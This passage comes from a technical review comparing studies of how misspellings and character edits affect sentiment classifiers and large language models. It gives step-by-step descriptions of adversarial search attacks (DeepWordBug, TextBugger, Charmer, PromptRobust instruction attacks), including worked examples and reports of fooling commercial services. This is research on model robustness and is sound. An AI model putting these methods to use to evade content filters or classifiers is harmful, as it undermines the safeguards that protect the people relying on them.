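4. Take test reviews that also have the random label 1. Measure the model's accuracy on them with the edit and without it, and subtract the second figure from the first.

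A large difference means the model has learned to recognise the edit. Since the result depends on *p*, the team repeated the experiment with different probabilities and summarised the results by the area under the curve, with *p* on a logarithmic scale. They did this for eight kinds of edit and four models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and the simpler TextRNN) on IMDB, two-class Yelp and a set of paired questions.

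Edits that were easier to learn tended to cause larger drops in models that had not trained on them. Keyboard typos were in the middle of the range, with an average score of 1.58 on IMDB, compared with 1.36 for adding and removing spaces, 1.93 for similar-looking letters and 2.07 for replacing letters with digits, as in "qui3t". By this measure, ordinary typos should do less harm than the more exotic character edits. This is another reason not to read NL-Augmenter's character averages as results for typos.

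The learnability scores also differ between models. Typos had the lowest score of the eight edits for RoBERTa (1.37) but the third highest for BERT (1.79), so RoBERTa should cope with them better. In Moradi and Samwald's test, RoBERTa did slightly worse, losing 18.9 points to neighbouring-key replacements while BERT lost 16.7. That test used larger versions of both models and single sentences instead of whole reviews, so the findings do not directly contradict each other. Learnability measures how well a model detects an edit, and it cannot be converted into an expected drop for a given number of typos.

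### ChatGPT on misspelt IMDB reviews

Classifiers of this kind learn sentiment from a few thousand clean examples, which may contain no misspelt opinion words. Large language models are trained on far more text, much of it badly typed. One of the earliest tests of such a model on misspelt reviews found no effect.

Zhuo, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking*, tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 15 December 2022. (They are a different team from the Zhuo and colleagues who studied arithmetic problems.) They took the misspelling procedure, whose edits were inspired by NL-Augmenter, from HELM, a broad Stanford benchmark for language models. They compared ChatGPT with InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, and GLM, a Chinese-English model with 130 billion parameters. The two comparison models received five solved examples in the prompt, while ChatGPT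 received none.

| Model | Unaltered IMDB reviews | Misspelt | Changed formatting | Rewritten to alter the sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.7% |
| InstructGPT | 93.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 91.2% |
| GLM | 95.2% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 92.9% |

The formatting changes include lower-casing, extra spaces and contractions such as "don't" for "do not". The rewritten reviews come from a collection in which small edits to the wording are meant to change the right answer.

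Misspelling the reviews left ChatGPT's accuracy unchanged to the first decimal place, while InstructGPT lost 0.8 points and GLM 0.2. By contrast, the GPT-3.5-turbo model tested by Tao and colleagues, a close relative of this ChatGPT, lost 22.8 points on the same dataset. The ChatGPT test also used strict scoring. A program compared each reply with the correct label and ignored only small differences such as capitals and punctuation, so accuracy would have fallen if the typos had often led ChatGPT to comment on the spelling instead of answering.

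Zhuo, Huang and colleagues do not give the edit rate or the number of reviews, only that they used a random 80% of each dataset. If a 230-word review contained only a few typos, the test would be very mild and a zero drop would be no surprise. Accuracy could also stay the same if equal numbers of predictions changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The paper's commentary is also unreliable. It describes an average loss of about 5% for InstructGPT and GLM, but the relative drops in its IMDB table average about 1%.

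### FLUKE

The most informative test to compare with the GPT results comes from *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025). It makes a known, very small edit to the same kind of sentences and uses one of the same models. *FLUKE* has 17 tests, each of which makes a small change to existing test items, such as misspelling a word, changing its capitals, negating the sentence or rewriting it in casual English. A 2026 revision added newer models and tasks. The sentiment data come from SST-2, with about 100 altered sentences per test.

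GPT-4o made the edits, following a separate instruction for each test. For the spelling test, it added a letter, left one out or swapped two. The printed examples are "beautifull", "fantstic" and "dael" for "deal". The team applied most changes only once per item, so a misspelt sentence should contain one wrong letter or pair of letters, about the same edit rate as in Moradi and Samwald's test with a cap of one. Two of the three examples are opinion words. If that is typical, the test is harsher in that respect than one that places errors at random, although "beautifull" is a mild error that surely appears in models' training data.

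The team hired annotators through the crowdsourcing site Prolific to check the altered texts in two stages. In the first, four annotators per item read the instruction for the change, the original text and the altered text, and decided whether the change was correct. The team discarded the answers of annotators who failed more than one of four control questions, and kept an item if most of the remaining annotators accepted it. In the second stage, the team asked annotators to label the altered texts from scratch, ignoring typos, so that it could correct labels that the change had made wrong.

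It is doubtful how far this applies to the spelling items. The published first-stage quality figures cover 14 tests but leave out spelling, capitals and punctuation, and the second-stage figures for sentiment cover only negation. The team may reasonably have thought that one wrong letter needed no check, but the spelling results rest on the original SST-2 labels and should not be described as resting on human-checked ones.

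**How they measured the effect.** The first version of the paper used a weighted difference. With *A* for accuracy on the original items and *B* for accuracy on the altered ones, both in percent, it is

(*B* − *A*) × log *A* / log 100

The weight makes a loss count slightly more if the model's accuracy was higher to begin with. A fall from 90% to 80% scores −9.8, and a fall from 50% to 40% scores −8.5. But errors and corrections cancel out in this formula, as they do in an ordinary accuracy drop.

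The revised version replaces it with a measure called unrobustness, which for sentiment is the flip rate. The flip rate depends on whether the model's answers are correct, so it also works for negation, where 53% of the altered sentences received a new label. A perfect model would change its answer on all of those sentences and still have a flip rate of zero.

The table gives flip rates on SST-2, in percent, for six of the tests. The team fine-tuned three small models, BERT, GPT-2 and T5, on the task and gave the other five models a written instruction.

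| Model | Spelling | Capitals | Casual style | Singaporean English | Added opinion | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 19.0 | 22.9 |
| GPT-2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| T5 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 15.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
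| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 17.7 |

A single misspelling had no effect on GPT-4o, GPT-5 or DeepSeek R1. It also had no effect on T5, a far smaller fine-tuned model from 2019, so a model does not need to be very capable to pass this test.

Otmakhova and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.0 to 0.0 for the cells with zero flips in 100 sentences, which cannot be right because the true rate could still be above zero. Their other intervals match Wilson's standard formula for proportions, which gives an upper limit of 3.7% for zero flips in 100. A common rule of thumb gives about 3%. Pooling the three models' results to claim zero flips in 300 would be a mistake, because all three were tested on the same 100 sentences.

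Claude 3.5 has the highest flip rate for spelling, but the spelling errors may not be the cause, because its answers were unstable in almost every test. It flipped on 9% of sentences that had only become longer or shorter and on 12% of those with a changed connecting word, and its average over all 17 tests was 8%. Its six flips for spelling are below that average. Sending each unaltered sentence twice and counting the flips would have been a useful control, since some models give different answers to the same prompt.

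For most models, changes of style did more harm than misspellings, and negation did much more. GPT-4o had no flips for spelling, 3% for casual style and about 17% for negation. Negation is harder partly because it changes the meaning, often in a way that is difficult to pin down. Otmakhova and colleagues found that models tend to label a sentence with a double negative as negative even when it is praise. Some flips may also come from debatable labels. The five large language models all have flip rates between 15.6% and 17.7%, and such different models might agree so closely because they fail on the same ambiguous sentences. The results for added opinions need similar care, because an extra phrase of praise or blame can change the right answer, and the published figures for relabelling do not include that test.

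The team also tried telling GPT-5 in advance what kind of change to expect. For spelling changes on SST-2, the flip rate was already 0% without the warning, so the warning could not lower it. With the warning, the rate rose to 1%, a difference of one sentence.

The prompt design rules out two possible explanations for the drops Tao and colleagues found. The models had to answer with 1 for positive or 0 for negative, so they could not copy a misspelt label into their reply. Tao and colleagues changed only the review sentence, so a corrupted instruction could not have caused the drops either.

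### Comparison by edit rate

The table orders the results by the number of words damaged and lists studies that give no rate last. Drops are in percentage points. The 5% chance of deletion in Tao and colleagues' settings could apply to each word or to each character, so the table gives figures for both readings.

| Study | Data | Words damaged per text | Models | Texts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
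| Otmakhova and colleagues | SST-2 | 1 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, T5 | 100 | 0% flips |
| Otmakhova and colleagues | SST-2 | 1 | Llama 3.1, BERT, GPT-2, Claude 3.5 | 100 | 3–6% flips |
| Moradi and Samwald | SST | 1 | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | 2,210 | drop of 14–19 |
| Moradi and Samwald | SST | 1 | ELMo | 2,210 | drop of 8–11 |
| Tao and colleagues | SST-2 | about 1 or about 4 | four GPT models | not given | drop of 19–25 |
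| Moradi and Samwald | SST | up to 4 | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | 2,210 | drop of 21–22 |
| Tao and colleagues | IMDB | about 9 to 48 | four GPT models | not given | drop of 17–23 |
| Dhole and colleagues | SST-2 | not given | RoBERTa | about 174 | drop of 16.5 |
| Dhole and colleagues | IMDB | not given | RoBERTa | not given | drop of 26 |
| Zhuo, Huang and colleagues | IMDB | not given | ChatGPT, GLM, InstructGPT | not given | drop of 0–0.8 |

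Moradi and Samwald's rows with one damaged word cover the four basic edits, and their row with up to four damaged words is an average over all seven kinds of edit.

The edit rate does not explain the disagreement, because studies with the same rate also disagree. BERT lost 14 to 17 points in Moradi and Samwald's test after one basic edit, while in FLUKE one misspelling flipped 4% of its answers (confidence interval 1.6% to 9.8%). The flip rate can never be lower than the accuracy drop, so the two results are further apart than they look. The BERT models differed in size, and GPT-4o's typos in FLUKE may be milder than random ones. But BERT still lost 14.3 points in Moradi and Samwald's test from a doubled letter, which is about as mild as a typo gets.

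The most direct comparison with Tao and colleagues is for GPT-4o, which lost 19.4 points on SST-2 in their test. If their program damaged one word per sentence on average, a single missing letter would have to change the model's answer for more than a fifth of the sentences. A model that fragile would almost certainly change at least one answer on FLUKE's 100 sentences.

At the higher rate, with about four damaged words per sentence, the numbers are less extreme. If the edits act independently, each would have to flip about 5% of the answers to produce a total of 19.4%. A model with a 5% flip rate would pass 100 sentences without a flip about once in 200 attempts. But the edits might not act independently. A damaged word is harder to work out from the words around it when those are damaged too, so four errors could do much more than four times the harm of one. In Moradi and Samwald's figures,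 by contrast, later edits do less harm than the first, but those figures come from weaker models and are unexplained.

A difference in edit rate could therefore explain part of the gap on SST-2, but only if the higher rate is correct and the damage compounds. The question remains open for IMDB, because ChatGPT's result of zero would be consistent with almost any other result if the misspellings were mild enough.

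These results fit well with the suspicion that Tao and colleagues' program also damaged the instruction, since the large language models that received misspelt reviews with an intact instruction were hardly affected. A damaged instruction cannot explain the drops in Moradi and Samwald's test, because their fine-tuned classifiers receive no instruction. Their code is public, so rerunning it and counting how many predictions flip with one edit and with none could show whether changing a single letter really did that much damage.

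## Edits selected because they cause errors

A search tries edits on the model and keeps only those that push it towards the wrong label, whereas the tests described so far placed typos without first checking how the model reacted. Suppose a sentence allows 200 different one-letter edits, and two of them make the model err. A random edit has a 1% chance of causing an error, but a search that tries all 200 is certain to find both edits that do. If every sentence in a test set were like this, and the model classified them all correctly before the edits, random edits would lower its accuracy from 100% to 99%, while the search would lower it to zero.

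Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, express this worst case as a formula. Let *A*(*s*) be the set of permitted edited versions of a sentence *s*, let *y* be the correct label, and let *C*(*s*′) be the model's label for the version *s*′. The robustness of the model is then

*R* = average over *s* of [ minimum over *s*′ in *A*(*s*) of **1**(*C*(*s*′) = *y*) ]

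where **1** equals 1 if the model's label is correct and 0 if it isn't. The minimum is 1 only if the model gets every permitted version right, so one bad edit is enough to make the whole sentence count as an error. For random edits, an average over the versions takes the place of the minimum.

### Two searches on one review

Trying every edit takes too long on a long review, so most programs first look for the words that most affect the classification. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, a program that works in three steps.

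1. Replace each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word, and record how far the model's score for its original answer falls. Suppose the model gives "The story is stupid and obvious." a score of 0.95 for "negative". Hiding "The", "is" or "and" makes no difference, but the score falls to 0.94 without "story", 0.82 without "obvious" and 0.70 without "stupid".
2. Rank the words by the size of the fall. Here "stupid" comes first and "obvious" second.
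3. Make a random swap, replacement, deletion or insertion in the top word, then in the next one, until the edits reach a fixed limit. With a limit of two deletions, the result could be "The story is stpid and obvous."

DeepWordBug searches for the words to edit but picks the letters at random, and it doesn't check whether the model misclassifies the finished text. Gao and colleagues also propose word scores for models that process a text in order. One compares the model's output for "The story is stupid" with its output for "The story is". Another compares its outputs for "stupid and obvious" and "and obvious".

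The program in *TextBugger* also searches for the best way to damage each word:

1. Split the review into sentences and have the model classify each one separately. Discard any sentence whose label differs from that of the whole review, and start with the one that has the highest score. The example has only one sentence.
2. Delete each word in turn and rank the words by the fall in the score. Suppose "stupid" comes first again.
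3. Make several altered versions of that word and try each of them in the sentence.
4. Keep the version that lowers the score for the correct label most.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Give up if a separate program rates the edited text as too different in meaning from the original. Otherwise, go on to the next word.

For "stupid", step 3 could produce the following versions.

| Type of edit | Version | Score for "negative" |
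|---|---|---|
| Deletion | stpid | 0.78 |
| Swapping | stuipd | 0.74 |
| Similar-looking character or neighbouring key | stup1d | 0.66 |
| Word with a similar meaning | silly | 0.88 |

The program would keep "stup1d" and move on to "obvious". If "obvi0us" then lowered the score to 0.41, the label would change to "positive" and the search would end with "The story is stup1d and obvi0us." TextBugger can also split short words with a space. It sometimes replaces whole words, so its results don't measure character edits alone.

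### Random and searched edits on the same models

Both papers include a control in which the program picks the words at random. Gao and colleagues report accuracy before and after the edits, while *TextBugger* gives the share of attacks that succeed.

| Data and model | Words picked at random | Words picked by search |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class Yelp, network that reads words, up to 30 edits | 95.9% → 95.4% | 95.9% → 34.5–70.2% |
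| Two-class Yelp, network that reads characters, up to 30 edits | 95.3% → 91.2% | 95.3% → 42.8–86.5% |
| IMDB, three classifiers | 0.8–2.7% succeed (10% of words edited) | 86.7–95.2% succeed (4–7% of words edited) |
| Rotten Tomatoes excerpts, three classifiers | 1.5–2.1% succeed (10% of words edited) | 80.2–92.7% succeed (6–10% of words edited) |

The Yelp results for searched edits are ranges because Gao and colleagues tried four ways of ranking the words. Some of these accuracies are far below the 50% expected from guessing. Random edits, however severe, should at worst reduce a two-class model's accuracy to about that level, but a search can reduce it to zero because it selects edits that cause errors.

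These old models handled random edits surprisingly well. Gao and colleagues report an average of 130 words per Yelp review, so 30 edits damage about 23% of the words. The word-reading network treats nearly every misspelling as the same unknown word, so it lost almost a quarter of the text, yet its accuracy fell by only half a point. If the 5% chance in Tao and colleagues' settings applied to each character, their random deletions damaged a similar share of words. Much stronger GPT models nevertheless lost 21.5 to 25.5 points on Yelp in their tests, which is further reason to doubt that missing letters in the reviews caused those drops.

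*TextBugger* also reports attacks on the 2018 versions of commercial services, where the program could only submit texts and read the labels or scores returned. The attacks' success rate on IMDB was 100% against Amazon's and Microsoft's services and 70% against Google's. The program needed to change only 1.2% of the words to fool Amazon's service, or two to three words per review.

TextBugger tested whether its edits changed the texts' meaning by having 297 paid workers label original and edited texts from IMDB and a collection of toxic comments. The workers agreed with the original label on 95.5% of the unedited texts and 94.9% of the edited ones. This is better evidence than Moradi and Samwald's check, because the workers had to classify the texts themselves. They also noticed only 30% of the program's edits, compared with 38% of the errors already in the texts.

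Edits that fool one model often fail on another, because most of the damage comes from weaknesses the models don't share. On IMDB, texts made to fool one of the three classifiers fooled other classifiers and services only 14.5% to 31.4% of the time. That is still far more often than random edits did, presumably because the search tends to pick words such as "awful", "stupid" and "worst", which affect the output of any sentiment classifier.

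### A single letter chosen by trial

SST-2 sentences are short enough for a program to try every edit. Pruthi and colleagues did this with a BERT model trained on the two-class data. Their program could swap, drop, add or replace a letter, but it did not change the first or last letter of a word, common function words, or words of fewer than four letters. One edit per sentence lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, or to 64.1% when the program could only swap letters.

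For about half of the sentences that BERT had classified correctly, the program found at least one single-letter edit that changed the answer. None of the edits it tried changed the answer for the other half, even though a single seven-letter word allows more than 100 different insertions.

Pruthi and colleagues also found that models reading characters or pieces of words were more vulnerable to the search than models reading whole words. In Moradi and Samwald's tests with random edits, by contrast, ELMo, which reads characters, usually lost the least performance. A whole-word model turns most misspellings of "stupid" into the same unknown word, which gives the search few distinct inputs to try. A model that reads characters receives a different input for every misspelling, so even if it handles the average typo better, the search is more likely to find one that produces the wrong answer.

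*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) separates the choice of word from the choice of typo. It ranked words by importance, using the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the model's representation of a word affects the loss (a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse). It then put typos in the most important, least important or random words of the SST-2 validation sentences. BERT's accuracy without the typos was 92.9%.

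| Typos allowed | Most important words | Random words | Least important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 54.1% | 67.1% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

A single typo lowered performance by 23.9 points when it was in the most important word and by 1.2 points when it was in the least important. Even ten typos in unimportant words lowered performance less than one typo in the most important word.

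In the middle column, the program picks a word at random but then tries several typos in it and keeps the most harmful one, so the edits are less random than the heading suggests. This explains how accuracy could fall to 39.3%, well below chance. A fully random typo should lower accuracy by less than the 6.8 points in the first row. Moradi and Samwald's BERT model lost 14 to 17 points from one random letter edit, which looks even stranger by comparison. GPT-4o's loss of 19.4 points in Tao and colleagues' test is close to what BERT lost when a program misspelt the most important word in the text.

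Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues also gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos. With one typo in each of 100 sentences, the participants noticed about 16 when the typos were in the words most important to the model and 20 when they were in the least important. People seem to notice a misspelt "it" more easily than a misspelt opinion word, though misspelling "it" makes almost no difference to the model.

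### Charmer and the limits on permitted edits

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, search for positions in the text instead of words. Their program, Charmer, considers every character and every gap between characters, which comes to an average of 214 positions in an SST-2 sentence. With only the 26 lower-case letters and deletion to choose from, that would already allow almost 5,800 edits, some of them duplicates. Charmer reduces the number as follows:

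1. Put a space at each position in turn (or remove the character if it is already a space), and record how much the loss rises.
2. Select the 20 positions with the largest effect.
3. Try every available character at those positions, as well as deletion, and keep the edit that raises the loss most.
4. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise, rank the positions again and make another edit, up to a maximum of ten.

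The table gives the attack success rate on SST-2, the share of sentences that the model classified correctly before the edits but incorrectly after them. The average number of character edits is in brackets. For Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, the team used a faster version of Charmer that tries only one position per round.

| Program | BERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 68.5% (6.0) | 61.1% (6.9) | 41.9% (9.0) |
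| DeepWordBug | 81.4% (3.7) | 84.3% (4.6) | 50.8% (5.2) |
| Pruthi and colleagues' search | 90.9% (2.2) | 92.9% (2.5) | not tested |
| Charmer | 100% (1.5) | 99.5% (1.8) | 95.5% (2.6) |

Charmer edits only the sentence, not the instruction. It compares the probabilities that Llama 2 assigns to the possible labels, so a chatty or badly formatted reply can't count as an error. The 95.5% therefore measures how often editing a few characters can change which label Llama 2 rates most probable.

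Some of those reversals may be correct, however, because Charmer can change any character and so could turn "not" into "now" or "bad" into "rad". An edit that changes the sentiment is very effective at lowering the model's confidence in the original label, so a search will tend to find it. Random edits change the sentiment only occasionally. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.90 between the original and edited sentences for BERT, but that figure comes from a sentence-comparison program and doesn't establish that readers would still choose the original label.

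Measured worst-case accuracy also depends on which edits are allowed. Pruthi and colleagues added a word-recognition model to correct spelling before BERT classified the text, which raised accuracy under their one-letter attack from 45.8% to 75%. The Charmer attack searched for edits that would make BERT misclassify a sentence despite this correction. It succeeded on 70.3% of sentences when it could not change first letters, last letters or short words, could use only lower-case letters, and could edit each word at most once. Without these restrictions, it succeeded on every sentence.

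Another defence, which gives similarly spelt words the same code, did even better under the restrictions, allowing only 1.0% of attacks to succeed. Letting Charmer use characters other than lower-case letters raised the success rate to 98.1%. The defence works well against the typos it was designed for, but people also type stray capitals, digits and punctuation marks.

### Five models and the cost of a search

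In *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024) counted the many attempts needed to search for edits that cause errors. Using sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, they compared three attacks on BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and two smaller relatives of BERT called DistilBERT and ALBERT. The title refers to large language models, but these are fine-tuned classifiers like those Moradi and Samwald tested, and the results don't apply to chatbots.

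| Attack | Sentences misclassified | Words changed | Queries per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, found with Pruthi and colleagues' method | 50–90% | 1.6–1.8 | 339–381 |
| Words suggested by another BERT model | 80–100% | 2.4–3.1 | 85–135 |
| Words from a fixed list | 10–40% | 1.1–1.2 | about 2 |

Typos changed fewer words than the BERT-generated replacements but took about three to four times as many queries. Vitorino and colleagues point out that a company could notice hundreds of nearly identical requests and block them.

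The study's comparison of the models is less reliable. The typo attack caused errors on 50% of sentences for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, 80% for ALBERT and 90% for XLNet. All 15 of its misclassification rates are multiples of 10%, as they would be if each test used only ten sentences, but the paper doesn't give the number of sentences. With ten sentences, a result of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 76%, which overlaps with the interval for 90%.

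### Searching for a bad instruction

A program can also search for edits to the instruction. This is the approach of *PromptRobust*, formerly called PromptBench. Let *P* be the instruction, *x* a review, *y* its label and *f* the model. The search looks for the change *δ*, within a permitted set, that maximises

Σ *L*( *f*(*P* + *δ*, *x*), *y* )

where *L* is the loss and the sum runs over all the reviews. An attack on the reviews can choose a different edit for each one. Here, the same *δ* has to work for the whole dataset, so the program must run the dataset again for every version of the instruction it wants to try. This took about 100 passes on average. Even with the reduced sample of 200 sentences that the team used for ChatGPT, one bad instruction would need around 20,000 queries.

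The effort can be worthwhile because every review depends on the instruction. A typo that hides the word "stupid" in one review doesn't affect the others, but if the instruction no longer makes clear that the model should choose between "positive" and "negative", the model may fail on all of them.

*PromptRobust* applied seven attacks to the three best instructions of each of four types. Averaged over six models, the relative drop in performance on SST-2 was 25% for TextBugger and 18% for DeepWordBug. The standard deviations were 39 and 33 percentage points, so the effect varied widely between models and instructions.

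The following figures for SST-2 combine all seven attacks, which also include synonyms, irrelevant additions and instructions translated from other languages.

| Model | Average relative drop |
|---|---|
| UL2 | 3% |
| T5-large | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 17% |
| Llama 2 | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 24% |
| Vicuna | 83% |

UL2 and T5-large are Google models fine-tuned on many tasks with written instructions, and Vicuna is a chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA. Vicuna's drop is hard to interpret because its average clean accuracy on SST-2 was only 21%. Random guessing between the two classes would get about half right, so Vicuna must often have given the wrong kind of reply even before the attack. Excluding Vicuna lowers the average relative drop from 26% to 14%.

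A search on GPT-4 would have cost too much, so the team tested it only with instructions that had been effective against ChatGPT, and its figure is therefore not a worst case. They justified this by saying that such instructions transfer between models, but their own tests found little transfer. For example, DeepWordBug instructions made for ChatGPT caused an average relative drop of 3% in T5-large and 1% in UL2.

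GPT-4's performance also dropped much less with typos than the 24% suggests. Across all the datasets, its average relative drop was 2% to 3% for the two character-level attacks and 18% to 27% for the two that replace words. This makes it less likely that a misspelt instruction caused GPT-4's large drops in Tao and colleagues' test. It's still possible, because their program could have deleted letters from "positive" and "negative", whereas the label words stay intact in the altered classification instructions that *PromptRobust* prints.

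An additional test evaluated GPT-4 on SST-2 sentences from AdvGLUE, a collection of texts that other researchers had altered to cause errors. GPT-4 scored 63.5% with an intact instruction, 58.8% with one altered by TextBugger and 66.2% with one altered by DeepWordBug, but only 2% and 0% with instructions altered by the two word-replacement attacks. Guessing would still have produced many correct answers, so GPT-4 probably stopped giving usable labels. The paper includes an example of this failure, in which a model replied "None of the above choices" after a DeepWordBug attack.

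Five evaluators compared 100 of the altered instructions with the originals to check that the meaning was unchanged, and accepted at least 85% on average. One accepted example contains "Lool" for "tool", "deciRe" for "decide" and "grammXatically". People can understand these words, particularly with the original next to them, but few would type so many errors of this kind in one sentence. Excluding the rejected attacks hardly changed the results for SST-2, with average relative drops of 26% for TextBugger and 21% for DeepWordBug.

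### Letting the model repair the instruction

A simple remedy for misspelt instructions is to ask the model to correct them first, if it understands them well enough to do so. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tried this with Flan-T5 Large and Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024). They used SST-2 and two other classification tasks, with six instructions for each. DeepWordBug misspelt words, and another program, TextFooler, replaced them. Neither could alter the label words.

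In the repair step, which the paper calls self-denoising, the model receives a few examples of damaged instructions with their corrections and rewrites a new damaged instruction. A repeated version has the model correct its own output until nothing changes, for at most five rounds. The table gives average relative drops in accuracy. The two attack columns cover all three tasks, and the SST-2 column combines both attacks.

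| Method | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.7% | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| One repair | 1.6% | 13.0% | 7.7% |
| Repeated repair | 1.5% | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| Repeated repair by a model trained for it | 3.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

One repair removed about four fifths of the loss from misspellings without extra training. The models therefore had enough information to recognise most of the misspelled words. Wrong words were much harder to repair, probably because a plausible but unsuitable synonym doesn't make an instruction look damaged.

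The repair also worked better than having the model produce several versions of the instruction and take a majority vote, which left a relative drop of 3.7% for DeepWordBug. Another method, which replaced words to make the instruction more predictable to a language model, increased the drop to 11.0%, so making a text more predictable does not necessarily restore its meaning.

Agrawal and colleagues apply the repair to instructions that a search has already damaged. A search that included the repair step might find edits that survive it, as Charmer did with spelling correctors. This matters less for accidental typos, because people don't make them to defeat a corrector.

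### What the worst case says about ordinary typos

A complete search gives an upper bound on the harm that typos can do, because if no permitted edit changes the model's answer, no accidental typo of the same kind can change it either. In Pruthi and colleagues' test, one random typo per sentence could not have brought BERT's accuracy below 45.8%. This bound is very loose, because BERT still scored 86.1% in *Adv-BERT* with a typo in a random word. DeepWordBug, TextBugger and Charmer don't provide such a bound, because they skip most possible edits and can miss one that works.

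The worst-case result also doesn't measure how many edits are harmful. A sentence counts as an error whether the model misclassifies it after one possible edit in a thousand or after half of them. Someone typing a review would almost never cause a mistake in the first case, but would cause one about half the time in the second. The difference hardly matters for a spammer who can send hundreds of versions to a filter, so the worst-case result is the one to use there.

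Results from random edits should not be averaged with results from edits chosen by a search. Gao and colleagues' word-level network scored 95.4% on Yelp with random edits and 34.5% with the most effective search. The average, 65%, does not estimate its accuracy for ordinary users or under attack. With nine random tests and one search, the average for the same model would be 89%. The 34.5% figure would also change if the search were allowed more queries or more letter edits.

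The all-attack averages in *PromptRobust* have a similar problem because they combine searched typos with fixed additions such as "and true is true". The GPT-4 figures also rely on searches against a different model. Grouping studies by title would also misclassify Tao and colleagues' random deletions as searched edits.

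## The same kinds of typing error in other tasks

Reviewers tend to make their opinion plain in several ways, so it is usually easy to tell whether a review is positive. If a few typos can lower a model's score by 20 points on that task, they should do more harm on tasks where the answer depends on a single word or number. Researchers have made the same kinds of edit to arithmetic problems, exam questions, voice commands and medical reports, so their results can be compared with those for reviews.

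### Why repeated cues should help

Suppose a review calls a film "dull", "clumsy" and "a waste of money", and any one of these phrases is enough to classify the review as negative. If typos make each phrase unreadable with probability *q*, independently of the others, all three are unreadable with probability *q*³. With *k* such phrases, the probability is *q*ᵏ.

Unlike the review, an arithmetic problem such as "Each box holds 12 pens. Ann buys 3 boxes and gives away 5 pens" requires the model to have every fact. If a problem has *m* necessary facts, the probability of losing at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. When *q* is 10%, the review becomes unreadable 0.1% of the time, and a problem with three necessary facts 27% of the time. For a question such as "What is the capital of Iran?", the figure is 10%, because the question depends on one name. Replacing one letter could also turn it into a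 question about Iraq.

Many real reviews contain both praise and criticism, so hiding one phrase can change the model's answer. The argument can still be tested. If it is right, accuracy should fall less on texts with many cues than on texts with few. On texts with many cues, it should barely fall at low edit rates and then drop quickly at higher ones, whereas on tasks where the answer depends on one word, it should fall roughly in proportion to the edit rate.

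### Typos that follow the keyboard

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, compared several tasks using MulTypo, a program that imitates typing on the keyboards of 12 languages. It works as follows:

1. Multiply the number of words by the chosen edit rate to get the number of typos.
2. Pick a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because people make more errors in longer words. Skip numbers, whether in digits or in words.
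3. Pick a position in the word. The first letter is never chosen, and later letters are more likely than earlier ones.
4. Insert a letter with a probability of 15.25%, or replace, delete or swap with a probability of 28.25% each. Replacements and insertions use the key immediately to the left or right, and swaps involve only letters typed with different hands.
5. Halve that word's weight, so that the next typo probably falls elsewhere, and repeat.

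To check whether the typos looked natural, the team showed people 30 sentences in their language, half edited by MulTypo and half by a program that ignored the keyboard layout. English speakers judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the other 15. MulTypo also did better in every other language except Arabic. However, the instructions gave adjacent-key errors as an example of natural typos, so participants knew what to look for. Ratings also fell as the edit rate rose, so the tests with the most typos are the least like ordinary typing.

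The team then tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. They set the number of typos at 10%, 40% or 70% of the number of words and left the instruction intact. At the 10% rate, Qwen's accuracy barely changed on inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), but fell from just over 50% to about 45% on reading comprehension. On arithmetic, it fell from about 40% on clean text to 27% at the 70% rate.

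These averages cover several languages, and scores fell less in English than in most of the others. With 10% typos, OLMo's average score in English fell by 3.0% in relative terms and Qwen's by 5.6%, while Gemma's rose slightly, from 56.4 to 57.5. In Russian, Gemma's score fell by 11.9%. The English figures are the relevant comparison for results on English reviews.

### Is arithmetic really more fragile?

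Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos hurt reasoning more than classification. That fits the argument about repeated cues, but their most detailed results are less clear. The table gives the accuracy of one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. The random edits are not based on keyboard layout.

| Task | Chance level | MulTypo at 10%, 40%, 70% | Random edits at 10%, 40%, 70% |
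|---|---|---|---|
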